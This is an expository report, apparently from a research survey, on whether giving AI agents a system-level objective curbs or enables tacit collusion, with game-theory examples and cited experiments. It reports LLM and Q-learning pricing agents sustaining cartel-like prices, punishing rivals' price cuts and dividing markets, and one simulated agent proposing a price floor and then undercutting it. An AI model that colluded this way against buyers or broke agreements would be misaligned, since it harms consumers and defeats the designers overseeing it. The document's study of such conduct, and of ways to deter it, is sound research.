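# Does telling agents the system-level objective curb collusion or make it easier?

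## The question and the game theory it needs

Tacit collusion occurs when competitors maintain an outcome that benefits them and hurts everyone else, without agreeing to do so. For example, two firms may both keep prices high because each expects that cutting them would start a price war. Firms have begun to leave such decisions to AI agents, and builders of AI systems also put agents in teams that are meant to cooperate. In both settings, a designer sets the rules and decides what to tell the agents. The designer may be a platform, a firm, a regulator or an engineer, and has a system-level objective, which is the quantity the whole system should maximise, such as total welfare or the team's output. Telling agents this objective can help them serve it, but can also help them coordinate against it. The same is true of telling them about the other agents and the market.

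Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies, each run by one or more LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses the actions, guided by a written prompt. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. In a later simulation by the same company, covered in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), three models ran competing machines on one busy street and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

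That is an attempt at an explicit deal because it was made by email. Without emails, the designer of such a street would still have to write three prompts and decide whether they should mention the company's wish to keep the whole street well supplied, the neighbouring machines' takings last week, yesterday's prices next door, or Saturday's street fair.

### What a designer can put in the prompt

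Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) study a controlled version of this problem in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, setting two GPT-4 pricing agents against each other in runs of 300 rounds. They told each agent that its top priority was its user's long-run profit. They also gave it the cost per unit, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous round. They did not tell it the demand curve, the rival's profits, or that the rival was also a program.

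Prices settled above the level that one-off competition would produce, and how far above depended on a few lines of text. One wording ended by telling the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other invited risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. With 21 runs of each, the first wording gave substantially higher prices, and total profits close to a monopolist's. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found the same gap, but at lower prices that were not near the monopoly level. With the first wording, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, against 29 percent with the second.

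The question involves four distinct kinds of information: the system-level objective, the other agents' payoffs (what each one earns), their past actions (such as the prices they charged or the quantities they sold), and the market state. The market state is the set of conditions that affect everyone's profit, above all the current level of demand. Fish and colleagues gave their agents the past actions and left them to work out the rest.

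Researchers often give participants several kinds of information at once, which makes the effects hard to separate. Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, reviewed 89 laboratory studies and recorded what participants saw after each round. In the market experiments, feedback on each rival's choice and feedback on each rival's earnings had a correlation of 0.70. A message's effect also depends on how precise it is and whether it is common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone has it. Information design is the field concerned with choosing these features while the rules and payoffs stay fixed.

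A designer can give an agent the system-level objective as a goal ("maximise total welfare") or mention it as a fact ("the platform wants total welfare to be high; your job is to maximise your own profit"). Giving it as a goal changes the agent's payoffs, and therefore the game. If the objective is only mentioned as a fact, the payoffs stay the same, and an agent interested only in its own profit has no reason to act differently unless the fact changes what it expects of the other agents or the designer.

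With LLM agents, the distinction between informing and steering is less clear. Fish and colleagues asked agents given the first wording whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, and the agents consistently answered yes. The matching sentence in the second prompt therefore gave them no new information. The second prompt differed in other ways too, so we can't attribute the lower prices to that sentence alone. Still, a sentence in a prompt directs attention as well as conveying facts, so a designer who means only to inform agents may end up steering them.

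### Two sellers, one market

One example covers the rest of the theory. Two sellers offer the same good and have no costs. Each decides how much to sell, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If the rival sells *r*, a seller who sells *q* earns *q*(12 − *r* − *q*), which is largest when *q* is half of 12 − *r*.

Suppose first that the sellers meet once. Each seller's quantity is a best reply to the other's only when both sell 4, which sets the price at 4 and earns each seller 16. This is the Nash outcome, in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If the sellers instead share equally the quantity that maximises their combined profit, each sells 3, the price rises to 6, and each earns 18. This joint-profit outcome is the benchmark for full collusion. In a single round, however, each seller can gain by deviating from it, because the best reply to a rival who sells 3 is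 to sell 4.5, which earns 20.25 and leaves the rival with 13.5.

| Outcome | Each sells | Price | Each earns | Buyers' gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-profit | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| One seller deviates | 4.5 and 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 | 28.1 | 61.9 |
| Nash | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Price of zero | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, which in this market is half the square of the total quantity. Total welfare is the buyers' gain plus the sellers' profits. When the sellers collude, they gain 4 between them and the buyers lose 14, so total welfare falls from 64 to 54.

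Even the Nash outcome falls short of the 72 that a price of zero would bring, so "competitive" in this literature does not mean ideal. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies LLM agents in a market where sellers choose quantities, also uses the Nash outcome as its benchmark and places it between perfect competition and monopoly.

Giving sellers a goal can lead to a different outcome from telling them that the designer has that goal. If both sellers take total welfare as their goal, they expand until the price reaches zero. If they only know that the designer cares about welfare and continue to maximise profit, selling 4 each remains the Nash outcome. A designer who asks them to maximise "the total earned", perhaps with good intentions, is in effect asking them to sell 3 each.

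### What repetition changes

Now suppose the same two sellers meet repeatedly, with no known last round. Each gives the next round a weight δ relative to the current one. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more patience. Both sellers follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each sells 3 as long as both have always sold 3, and sells 4 forever once either has departed from 3.

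A seller who sticks to the plan earns 18 in every round, which is worth 18/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who breaks it earns 20.25 once and 16 from then on. Sticking to the plan is at least as good if

18/(1 − δ) ≥ 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives 4.25δ ≥ 2.25, so δ must be at least 2.25/4.25, or about 0.53. The 2.25 is the immediate gain from deviating, and the 4.25 is the profit from deviating minus the profit under punishment. Nobody gains by abandoning the punishment, since 4 is the best reply to 4. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Networks Problem Set #9* derives the same threshold, 9/17, for the same market in smaller units.

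A discount factor threshold of 0.53 requires little patience. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, convert discount factors into interest rates using δ = 1/(1 + *R*). By this formula, 0.53 corresponds to an interest rate of almost 90 percent per round. Sellers who reprice every day easily meet this threshold.

A harsher punishment can lower the threshold below 0.53. In the problem set, it falls to about 0.39 if both sellers respond to a deviation by producing 4.5 each for one round, earning 13.5 each, and then return to 4, restarting the punishment if either refuses to take part. Less patient sellers can also collude partially. At δ = 0.3, grim trigger cannot hold them at 3 each, but it can hold them at about 3.45, for a profit of 17.6 each. Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. In the same market,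 the grim-trigger threshold is 0.57 with three sellers and 0.75 with ten, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, shows it rising towards 1 as the number grows.

This shows that collusion can be stable, but not that anyone will collude. Selling 4 in every round, regardless of what has happened before, is also an equilibrium at every discount factor. When sellers are patient, so are many patterns between that and full collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory "does not predict which of these equilibria will emerge".

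Experiments with people support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas, the simplest game in which each player gains by letting the other down. Among players in their fifteenth repeated game, 53 percent opened with the cooperative choice where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17 percent where it could not. The theory therefore identifies the conditions in which cooperation is more common, but even in those conditions about half the players did not open cooperatively, and the rate varied widely from game to game.

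Part of the reason is doubt about the other player. If the two sellers can sell only 3 or 4 units each, grim trigger can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.5. But a seller who thinks the rival is equally likely to play grim trigger or always sell 4 does better with grim trigger only once δ reaches 0.6. In the pooled data, cooperation rose to only 63 percent in games that met this stricter condition. Information matters so much in repeated games because the payoffs may already permit collusion when the agents have no reason to expect it from each other. A designer can unintentionally give them that reason in a message.

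### Cooperation has no fixed sign

The same arithmetic applies to two task agents that share a server. Each decides how many jobs to submit, and because load slows everything down, each job is worth 12 minus the total number of jobs. Left to themselves, each submits 4 and gets 16. If they hold back to 3 each, each gets 18. The temptation to submit 4.5 and the threshold of 0.53 are the same as before. But there are no buyers now, so total welfare is just the sum of what the two agents get. Restraint raises it from 32 to 36, whereas in the market the same restraint lowered it by 10.

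Fiala and Suetens compare two big families of experiments, on public goods and on cartels, and point out that both pose the same strategic problem, but cooperation affects the rest of society differently. In a public-goods game, people pay into a common pot whose return everyone shares, and each would rather let the others pay. In a cartel, each firm would rather let the others hold back from competing. A measure that makes people better at solving this problem is therefore welcome in a public-goods game but harmful in a cartel.

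Even the vocabulary can mislead. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studies a game whose payoffs, with the right parameters, are exactly those of the two sellers. It uses the term "social optimal solution" for the choices that maximise the agents' combined payoff. That term is correct for the shared server, but in a market it describes the cartel, because the combined payoff leaves out the buyers. A designer therefore has to decide whose gains count before asking whether some information makes agents cooperate more.

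### Two kinds of agent, two kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence on machines comes from Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm much simpler than an LLM. It keeps a table of running estimates of each action's value in each situation. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues made one set-up standard in 2020. It has 15 possible prices, and the situation is the pair of prices from the last round, so the table has 225 rows of 15 entries. In most rounds the algorithm charges the price with the highest entry in the current row, and occasionally it tries one at random. It then moves the entry for the price it charged part of the way towards the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the highest entry in the next row.

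Such an algorithm starts with no knowledge of markets, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts the time it takes to reach collusive prices at around 1.5 million rounds. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that newer learning algorithms can reach them within 50,000. LLM agents start with general knowledge from their training text, and the GPT-4 agents needed at most 300 rounds.

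Designers also control Q-learners and LLM agents differently. A Q-learner has no prompt, so its goal is the number the designer feeds it as profit, and its information is whatever defines the rows of its table. The designer therefore cannot tell it an objective without making it pursue that objective. With an LLM agent, the designer can set the goal, information and patience in text. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an agent instructed to maximise only immediate profit set out to undercut a patient rival.

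The common measure of collusion among such agents is an index that runs from 0 at the Nash outcome to 1 at the joint-profit outcome. Its value can depend on whether it is calculated from quantity or profit. If the two sellers offer 3.5 each, they are halfway from the Nash quantity of 4 to the joint-profit quantity of 3, so the quantity index is 0.5. Profit is then 17.5, which gives a profit index of 0.75.

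*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a stricter test from the economist Joseph Harrington, who would identify collusion by strategies that reward high prices and punish price cuts, whatever the price level. High prices alone can have other causes. An agent may follow a fixed markup, or may never have tried a price cut that would have been profitable. To test for punishment, researchers force one agent to cut its price and watch how the other responds. Tran and Yu (2026) did this in copies of running markets in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. Q-learning pricing agents responded with cuts 1.3 times as large as the forced cut, and the deviation lost money. Among nine LLM pricing agents that acted from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

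Yet a price cut in reply is weaker evidence of punishment than it seems. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners and confirmed both the high prices and the apparent retaliation, but found that a price increase set off the same reaction as a cut. The standard one-round undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, but the best available deviation raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. The algorithms therefore kept prices high even though cheating could still be profitable. Frick's newer algorithms did somewhat better at deterring cheating, learning punishments that made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations.

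Buyers pay 6 instead of 4 whether a threat or a habit keeps the price up, but the difference matters to a designer deciding what to disclose. Grim trigger works only if each seller can find out what the other did. Hiding past choices may therefore lower the price if that kind of threat sustains it, but may change nothing if the agents are simply following a habit.

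## Instructing agents to pursue the system objective

The most direct way to use a system-level objective is to give it to the agents as their goal. Whether that curbs collusion depends on whose gains the objective counts and how many agents have it.

### Whose gains the goal counts

Suppose each seller's agent puts weight *w* on total welfare and the remaining 1 − *w* on its own profit. Selling one more unit adds 12 − *q* − *r* to total welfare, which is the current price, because the next buyer values the good at that price and it costs nothing to make. The same unit adds only 12 − 2*q* − *r* to the seller's profit, since it also lowers the price of everything the seller was already selling. The agent expands until the weighted sum of the two effects is zero:

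*w*(12 − *q* − *r*) + (1 − *w*)(12 − 2*q* − *r*) = 0.

Its best reply is therefore (12 − *r*)/(2 − *w*). When both agents have the same weight, each sells 12/(3 − *w*), which rises from 4 at *w* = 0 to 6 at *w* = 1.

Suppose instead that each agent maximizes its own profit in full plus *t* times its rival's profit. Selling one more unit lowers the rival's profit by *r*, because the price of each of the rival's *r* units falls by 1. The agent stops adding units when 12 − 2*q* − *r* − *tr* = 0, so each sells 12/(3 + *t*). Output per agent falls from 4 at *t* = 0 to about 3.4 at *t* = ½ and to 3, the cartel quantity, at *t* = 1.

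Agents that care equally about both profits don't need a grim trigger to sustain this cartel, because selling 3 is their best reply even in a single round. Hiding past prices or making the agents short-sighted would therefore not restore competition. A marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale could accidentally give agents this goal by asking them to maximise total sales revenue, which equals their combined profit when there are no production costs. The same goal is right for agents on the shared server, where restraint hurts no buyers.

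A welfare goal that includes the buyers helps curb collusion, but leaves some room for it when the goal has only partial weight *w*. If both agents sell *q*, each agent's mixed goal has the value 12(1 + *w*)*q* − 2*q*², which is largest at *q* = 3 + 3*w*. For every *w* below 1, this is less than the 12/(3 − *w*) each sells when they choose separately, by 3(1 − *w*)²/(3 − *w*). Both agents would therefore still do better, by their own mixed goals, if they agreed to sell less.

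| Weight on welfare | Each sells, single round | Each sells, full collusion | Welfare, single round | Welfare, full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 64 | 54 |
| ¼ | 4.36 | 3.75 | 66.6 | 61.9 |
| ½ | 4.8 | 4.5 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| ¾ | 5.33 | 5.25 | 71.1 | 70.9 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 72 | 72 |

The gap between each agent's competitive and collusive output shrinks quickly, from 1 unit at *w* = 0 to 0.3 at *w* = ½. Once *w* exceeds ⅓, even fully colluding agents sell more than competing profit-maximisers. A partial welfare goal thus reduces the damage collusion can do, but it doesn't make collusion harder to sustain. At *w* = ½, an agent scores 40.5 a round on its goal if both sell 4.5, 40.69 if it deviates to its best reply of 5, and 40.32 if both return to the competitive output of 4.8. Grim trigger can then sustain collusion once the discount factor reaches 0.51, slightly below the 0.53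 that profit-maximisers need.

An agent must also be able to work out what serves the goal. Sellers see prices and sales but not how much buyers value what they buy, so "maximise total welfare" requires a calculation they usually can't do. In this market, a designer could instead tell each seller to expand output until the price equals the cost of one more unit, a rule that uses only what the seller knows. Few firms would adopt this rule voluntarily, since here it leaves them with no profit. It suits a designer who runs all the agents and cares about the buyers too.

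### When only some agents have the goal

A platform rarely writes every agent's prompt. If only one of the two sellers puts half its weight on welfare, it sells 6, the profit-maximising rival cuts back to 3, and total welfare rises from 64 to 67.5. The seller with the welfare goal earns 18 instead of 16, while the rival's profit drops to 9. The first seller gains because its agent's willingness to expand works as a commitment to high output, and the rival's best response is to produce less.

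Partial adoption can also backfire, as a small change to the server example shows. Suppose agent A's jobs cost nothing to prepare and agent B's cost 4 each. If each agent maximises its own payoff, A submits 5.33 jobs and B submits 1.33, for a combined payoff of 30.2. If the designer tells only A to maximise the combined payoff, A cuts back to 4 jobs because it now counts B's payoff as well. B then increases to 2, partly replacing A's jobs with costlier ones, and the combined payoff falls to 28. If both agents have the goal, or only B does, B submits nothing, A submits 6, and the combined payoff is 36.

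Theorists have studied this problem in congestion games, in which agents choose among roads or servers that slow down as more agents use them. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) considers road networks where each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Some drivers are completely altruistic, as benevolent self-driving cars might be, and the rest are completely selfish. For a broad class of networks, he calculates how much worse congestion can be with this mix than if everyone were selfish. This worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic and vanishes as the share approaches none or all. It also grows with how steeply delays rise as a road fills.

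Altruism gives better results in other congestion games. These results are usually measured by the price of anarchy, the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total delay possible. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) examines games in which each player uses a single resource and delay rises in proportion to use. If a fraction α of the players are fully altruistic and the rest fully selfish, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α). This bound falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the players are altruists and 1, the optimum, when all are. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) describes earlier work on games with negligibly small players, where the price of anarchy also falls as the players become more altruistic.

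These results are compatible with Brown's because a guarantee about the worst equilibrium across all games can improve even when altruism makes outcomes worse in a particular network. For the designer of a particular system, the relevant comparison is with the same system under selfish agents. Relative to that baseline, giving a cooperative instruction to only some of the agents can do harm that giving it to all of them would not.

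### A shared goal leaves agents to coordinate

Agents that all have the right goal still have to work out who should do what. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to study groups whose members want the same thing but act on different information. Members of such a team have no reason to cheat, but the team can still settle on a poor outcome that no member can improve by changing its own action alone.

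The collective-risk game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has this problem. Each agent either keeps 1 point or contributes it to preventing a disaster. If at least half contribute, everyone receives 2 points. With four agents, the group earns 10 points in total when exactly two contribute and 8 when all four do. It earns 4 when nobody contributes and only 3 when one does, because that agent's point is wasted.

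Four agents that all want the highest total agree that two of them should contribute, but they can't work out from the goal alone which two. If each tosses a coin, the expected total is 7.5, which is less than the 8 they get if everyone contributes. Over-contributing is therefore a sensible response to a goal that comes without roles. Willis and colleagues saw this when they gave agents either a collective or a selfish disposition. Groups made up mostly of collective agents contributed too much, and groups did best when about half the agents were collective. A designer could recover the lost points by naming the contributors, without telling the agents anything more about the objective.

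Agents that learn from experience also face the credit assignment problem. In the four-agent game, one agent's contribution adds 7 to the total if exactly one other agent contributes, but subtracts 1 if two others do. An agent that sees only the total can't easily tell which happened, and in a large team the others' choices make the effect of its own hard to detect. Engineers of multi-agent systems often replace the common score with a difference reward, which is the team's total minus what the total would have been without that agent's contribution.

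Suppose one of the original two agents on the server submits *q* jobs and the other submits *r*. The first agent's difference reward is the combined payoff, (*q* + *r*)(12 − *q* − *r*), minus the payoff without it, *r*(12 − *r*). The subtracted term doesn't depend on *q*, so the agent's best choice is the same as under the common score, but its reward now reflects its own effect on the payoff. However, the designer must be able to calculate what would have happened without the agent. Difference rewards also don't determine which of several good arrangements the team should settle on.

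### Prompts that state a collective goal

Willis and colleagues come closest to directly testing the effect of telling LLM agents to pursue a common objective. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a game strategy in ordinary language and then turn it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that was "collective", "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial", and the other half used words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each type for each of three games, enough to run groups of up to 256 agents for 20 rounds. Each agent saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

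The instruction changed behaviour greatly, though less in Gemini than in Claude or GPT. In a public-goods game that doubled the group's contributions, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68 percent of the time across all possible histories of the others' play, compared with 8 percent for its selfish ones. The figures for GPT were 67 and 9 percent. Gemini's were 39 and 14 percent, because its collective strategies typically cooperated only after everyone else had.

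Whether that commitment helped depended on the group. With Claude and GPT, welfare in the public-goods game collapsed once the share of collective agents dropped to around 40 percent. In the third game, agents harvested a shared resource that regrew more slowly the more they took. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, but a group of 64 managed the resource badly and reached only half of the possible welfare range, even when every agent had the collective instruction.

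Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and disposition of users who earned more. In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish agents, and welfare fell to between 4 and 23 percent of the possible range. In groups of four, welfare was between 57 and 91 percent of that range. So a collective instruction may not last in a large system if each user is free to replace it, even if it works well while everyone keeps it.

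Prompts may also have less influence than the model itself. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), agents could raise their own payoff at the system's expense or benefit the system at their own expense. They split into egoistic and altruistic types, and the split persisted across all the prompt variations. The paper attributes the split to the models rather than the wording. Willis and colleagues, by contrast, obtained large shifts with their prompts, though those prompts explicitly told agents what disposition to adopt.

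Public-goods and commons games have no outsiders, so a collective goal in them can't produce a cartel. Evidence from markets is thinner. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o instead of relying on prompts. They trained one on examples of purely self-interested choices in simple economic games. They trained the other on choices that also take into account what would happen if everyone acted the same way, a principle they take from Kant. They tested both versions and the original model in a repeated pricing duopoly.

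In theory, the Kantian version should be the worst for buyers. Suppose a seller puts weight *k* on the profit it would earn if the rival copied its choice, and 1 − *k* on its actual profit. Each seller then sells 12/(3 + *k*), the same formula as when each cares about its rival. If "everyone" means the two sellers, both would want everyone to restrict output.

Lu and colleagues found the opposite. Under prompts that implicitly encouraged collusion, all three versions priced above the Nash level, but the original model came close to the monopoly price and the Kantian version priced lowest. Under prompts that emphasised competition, the self-interested version priced at the Nash level and the Kantian version well below it. The model may have learned something broader from its training examples than the formula behind them, such as a reluctance to exploit others that extended to buyers. The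 experiment doesn't settle this, but it suggests that the equation used to train a model isn't enough to predict how the model will treat outsiders.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of stating the system-level objective in the agents' prompt. Willis and colleagues compared collective with selfish wording and had no neutral prompt, so their gap combines the effects of asking for cooperation and asking for selfishness. A cleaner test would run the same market with the same information under three goals: the seller's own profit, the sellers' combined profit, and total welfare including buyers. In the two-seller market, theory predicts that each seller would produce 4, 3 and 6 units under these goals, respectively. Comparing output under the second and third goals would show whether LLM agents notice that the sellers' combined profit leaves out buyers.

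### Wording that leaves the profit goal in place

Most evidence on how prompts affect agents in markets comes from experiments in which the agents aren't told a system objective. In the GPT-4 study by Fish and colleagues, one of two profit-seeking wordings led to much higher prices than the other, and follow-up tests help explain why.

The agents wrote plans after each round, and those whose prompt wording led to higher prices wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this thinking affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The next price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, the amount by which a monopolist's price exceeds cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. These effects are small for one round, but the agents'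 plans carry over between rounds, so a prompt that encourages a line of thought can affect prices repeatedly.

Attempts to steer agents away from that line of thought can fail. Fish and colleagues rewrote the lower-priced wording to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. By the logic of the discount factor, this should make collusion harder, but the average price over 12 runs barely changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the change. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because being told to value the future less still drew their attention to it. A more direct instruction worked better in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where pairs of agents told to maximise only immediate profit priced at about the competitive level, while patient pairs priced 22 percent above it.

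Prompt wording also matters in auctions. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often bid nearly the full value and kept 0.6 percent. The first statement would reduce an auctioneer's revenue even though it is true and doesn't mention the other bidder.

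The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave the higher-priced wording to GPT-5.2, and the average price settled at 1.79, between the Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. When they paired an agent given this wording with one given the lower-priced wording, the second agent charged less and earned more. As with prices, each firm therefore has a reason to choose the lower-priced wording if its rival keeps the higher-priced one, although both would earn more if both used the higher-priced wording.

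A designer who inspected any of these prompts for bad intentions would have found none. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) argues that reading prompts carefully isn't enough, because an agent's memory, its observations and how often it can change its price also shape its behaviour.

### Prohibitions, damages and sanctions

A designer can also leave the agents' profit goal alone and tell them what not to do. Garra added two sentences to the prompts of DeepSeek-V3.1 pricing agents, saying that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and that sustained high prices might lead to intervention or penalties. Nothing else changed, and no penalty followed. He compared this warning with two interventions that changed the market, using seven runs for each combination of wording and treatment.

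The first intervention subtracted expected damages from the profits that agents saw. A formula estimated the probability of detection from how far and how long prices had been above the Nash level, then multiplied it by each firm's accumulated overcharge (the excess over the Nash price times the units sold, with older overcharges counting for less over time). The agents didn't know about the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had recognised it. In the second intervention, a third seller entered and charged random prices close to the original Nash price.

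| Treatment | Index, higher-priced wording | Runs above Nash | Index, lower-priced wording | Runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 100% | −0.17 | 29% |
| Warning | 0.24 | 86% | −0.04 | 57% |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | 43% | −0.09 | 29% |
| Random entrant | −0.37 | 0% | −0.57 | 0% |

This is the usual collusion index, calculated from prices. For the entrant, it uses benchmarks recalculated for a market with three sellers. The warning cut the index by more than half under the wording that had produced high prices, but most runs stayed above the Nash level. Under the other wording, prices were already low and were slightly higher with the warning (1.45, compared with 1.40 without it). With only seven runs, that difference may be noise, but it is a reason to test warnings on agents that already set low prices, since mentioning high prices might also suggest the idea.

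Expected damages nearly eliminated the excess. In the two-seller example, they included part of the buyers' loss in the number the agent was trying to maximise, which is close to raising *w* without telling the agent. This approach doesn't depend on how an agent interprets a sentence about welfare, but the designer must know the competitive price or have a good estimate of it, and must control the profit figures that agents receive. The entrant had the largest effect, but it also took customers from both sellers, so its result combines ordinary competition with any disruption of collusion.

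*Institutional AI* compares a written prohibition with enforced sanctions on a larger scale. Two LLM firms each chose how much of two products to make, and each product was cheaper for one of the firms to make. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product to the other. The study graded this division from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of sales exceeded their levels in the Nash outcome. It tested six combinations of models, with a total of 90 runs under each set of rules.

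The prohibition banned coordinating on output, dividing products and restricting production to raise prices. It included an explanation that these practices harm consumers and a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored. The average grade barely moved, from 3.10 without any rules to 3.02, and the share of runs with the most severe grade fell from 50 to 44 percent. Pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents improved from 3.20 to 2.40, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents got worse, from 2.93 to 3.60.

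The text itself may be part of the reason. After listing the bans, it told each firm to choose the quantities that would "maximise YOUR firm's profit". The agents were therefore given the profit goal twice, while the prohibition carried no consequences. In this market, leaving the rival's product alone could also be profitable without any thought of coordination.

Under the third set of rules, a program monitored quantities and sales for signs of market division and moved offenders from a warning to fines to temporary suspension. Fines started at 35 percent of a round's profit and could reach all of it. The average grade fell to 1.82, and only 5.6 percent of runs received the most severe grade. The program had to act often to achieve this. It issued 427 fines over the 90 runs and took at least one measure in 81 of them.

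The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Each round, firms also received a notice of their status, which advised those under review or paying penalties to diversify across products. That advice is a concrete instruction, whereas the prohibition mostly named things to avoid. Testing the fines and the advice separately would distinguish their effects. The grade also measures how the firms divided the products, not what buyers paid, so the gain in total welfare is unknown.

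Written prohibitions sometimes work. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, GPT-5-mini agents that set prices responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. For a pricing agent, the instruction fairly obviously means charging less. It is harder for a firm to tell illegal market division from sensible specialisation when it chooses quantities of two products and can make one more cheaply. A designer who relies on wording alone would do better to describe the desired action, such as a price close to cost or a minimum output of each product, than to name the offence.

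## When agents know the objective but do not share it

An agent can know exactly what the designer wants and still care only about its own reward. This knowledge usually helps the designer, because an agent that knows which actions the rule rewards will choose them. But when several agents know the rule, they can also work out what they would gain by departing from it together.

### A pay rule that two agents can beat

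Suppose a designer pays each of two agents 10, plus the agent's own output, minus the other agent's output. Effort adds 4 to an agent's output, at a cost of 3 to that agent. If both work, their outputs cancel out and each ends up with 7. If both slack, each ends up with 10. If only one works, it ends up with 11 and the other with 6.

In a single round, working is better whatever the other agent does. It earns 7 instead of 6 against a worker, and 11 instead of 10 against a slacker. A designer who checked only this would expect full effort. But both agents prefer joint slacking to joint work, and repetition can sustain it. If each slacks until someone works, and then works forever, neither gains by breaking the pattern as long as

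10/(1 − δ) ≥ 11 + 7δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/4. The two sellers in the earlier market needed 0.53. These agents need less patience because working alone gains 1 once, while the punishment costs 3 in every later round. The designer pays out 20 a round either way and loses 8 units of output.

An agent that knows only that its pay rises with its own output would work. To see that both agents could gain by slacking together, it must also know that the other agent's output lowers its pay.

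The designer could make joint slacking unprofitable by paying each agent 6 plus its own output. Effort would still add 4 to an agent's pay, and the bill would still be 20 when both work, but joint slacking would leave each agent with 6 instead of 7. Designers still compare agents' outputs because this cancels out luck that the agents share, such as bad weather or a slow server. A compromise is to subtract only a fraction *s* of the other agent's output. Joint slacking then requires δ ≥ 1/(4*s*), so subtracting half raises the threshold to 0.5. Once *s* is ¼ or less, the agents gain nothing by slacking together.

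### Restraint among fruit pickers

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, found similar restraint on a British fruit farm. The farm at first paid pickers a rate per kilo that fell as the average worker in the field picked more that day, so each fast picker lowered everyone else's pay. During the season the farm switched to piece rates, which did not depend on other workers' output, and the average worker's productivity was at least 50 percent higher.

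Bandiera and colleagues concluded that, under relative pay, the pickers partly took into account the harm they did to others, especially when they worked alongside friends. Workers who cared only about their own pay would have ignored that harm. Under piece rates, working alongside friends made no difference.

Simple kindness could explain this, so they compared two crops. One grew low enough for pickers to see how fast their neighbours worked, while the other grew in tall, dense bushes that blocked the view. Workers held back only where they could see each other. That rules out pure altruism, since a picker who cares about a friend's pay has the same reason to slow down behind a bush. It fits restraint that workers maintain by watching each other, as we would expect from the pay example. It also makes it less likely that the pickers had simply improved with practice by the time the farm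 changed the scheme.

### Private information and side deals

Pickers in a low crop can see most of what matters about each other, but in other settings each agent has private information about its own costs or abilities, which can make a side deal hard to arrange. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, notes that the standard theory of contracts implicitly assumes that the designer communicates perfectly with every agent and that the agents do not communicate with each other. Theorists of collusion start from the opposite extreme, in which agents talk freely and can enforce secret contracts with each other.

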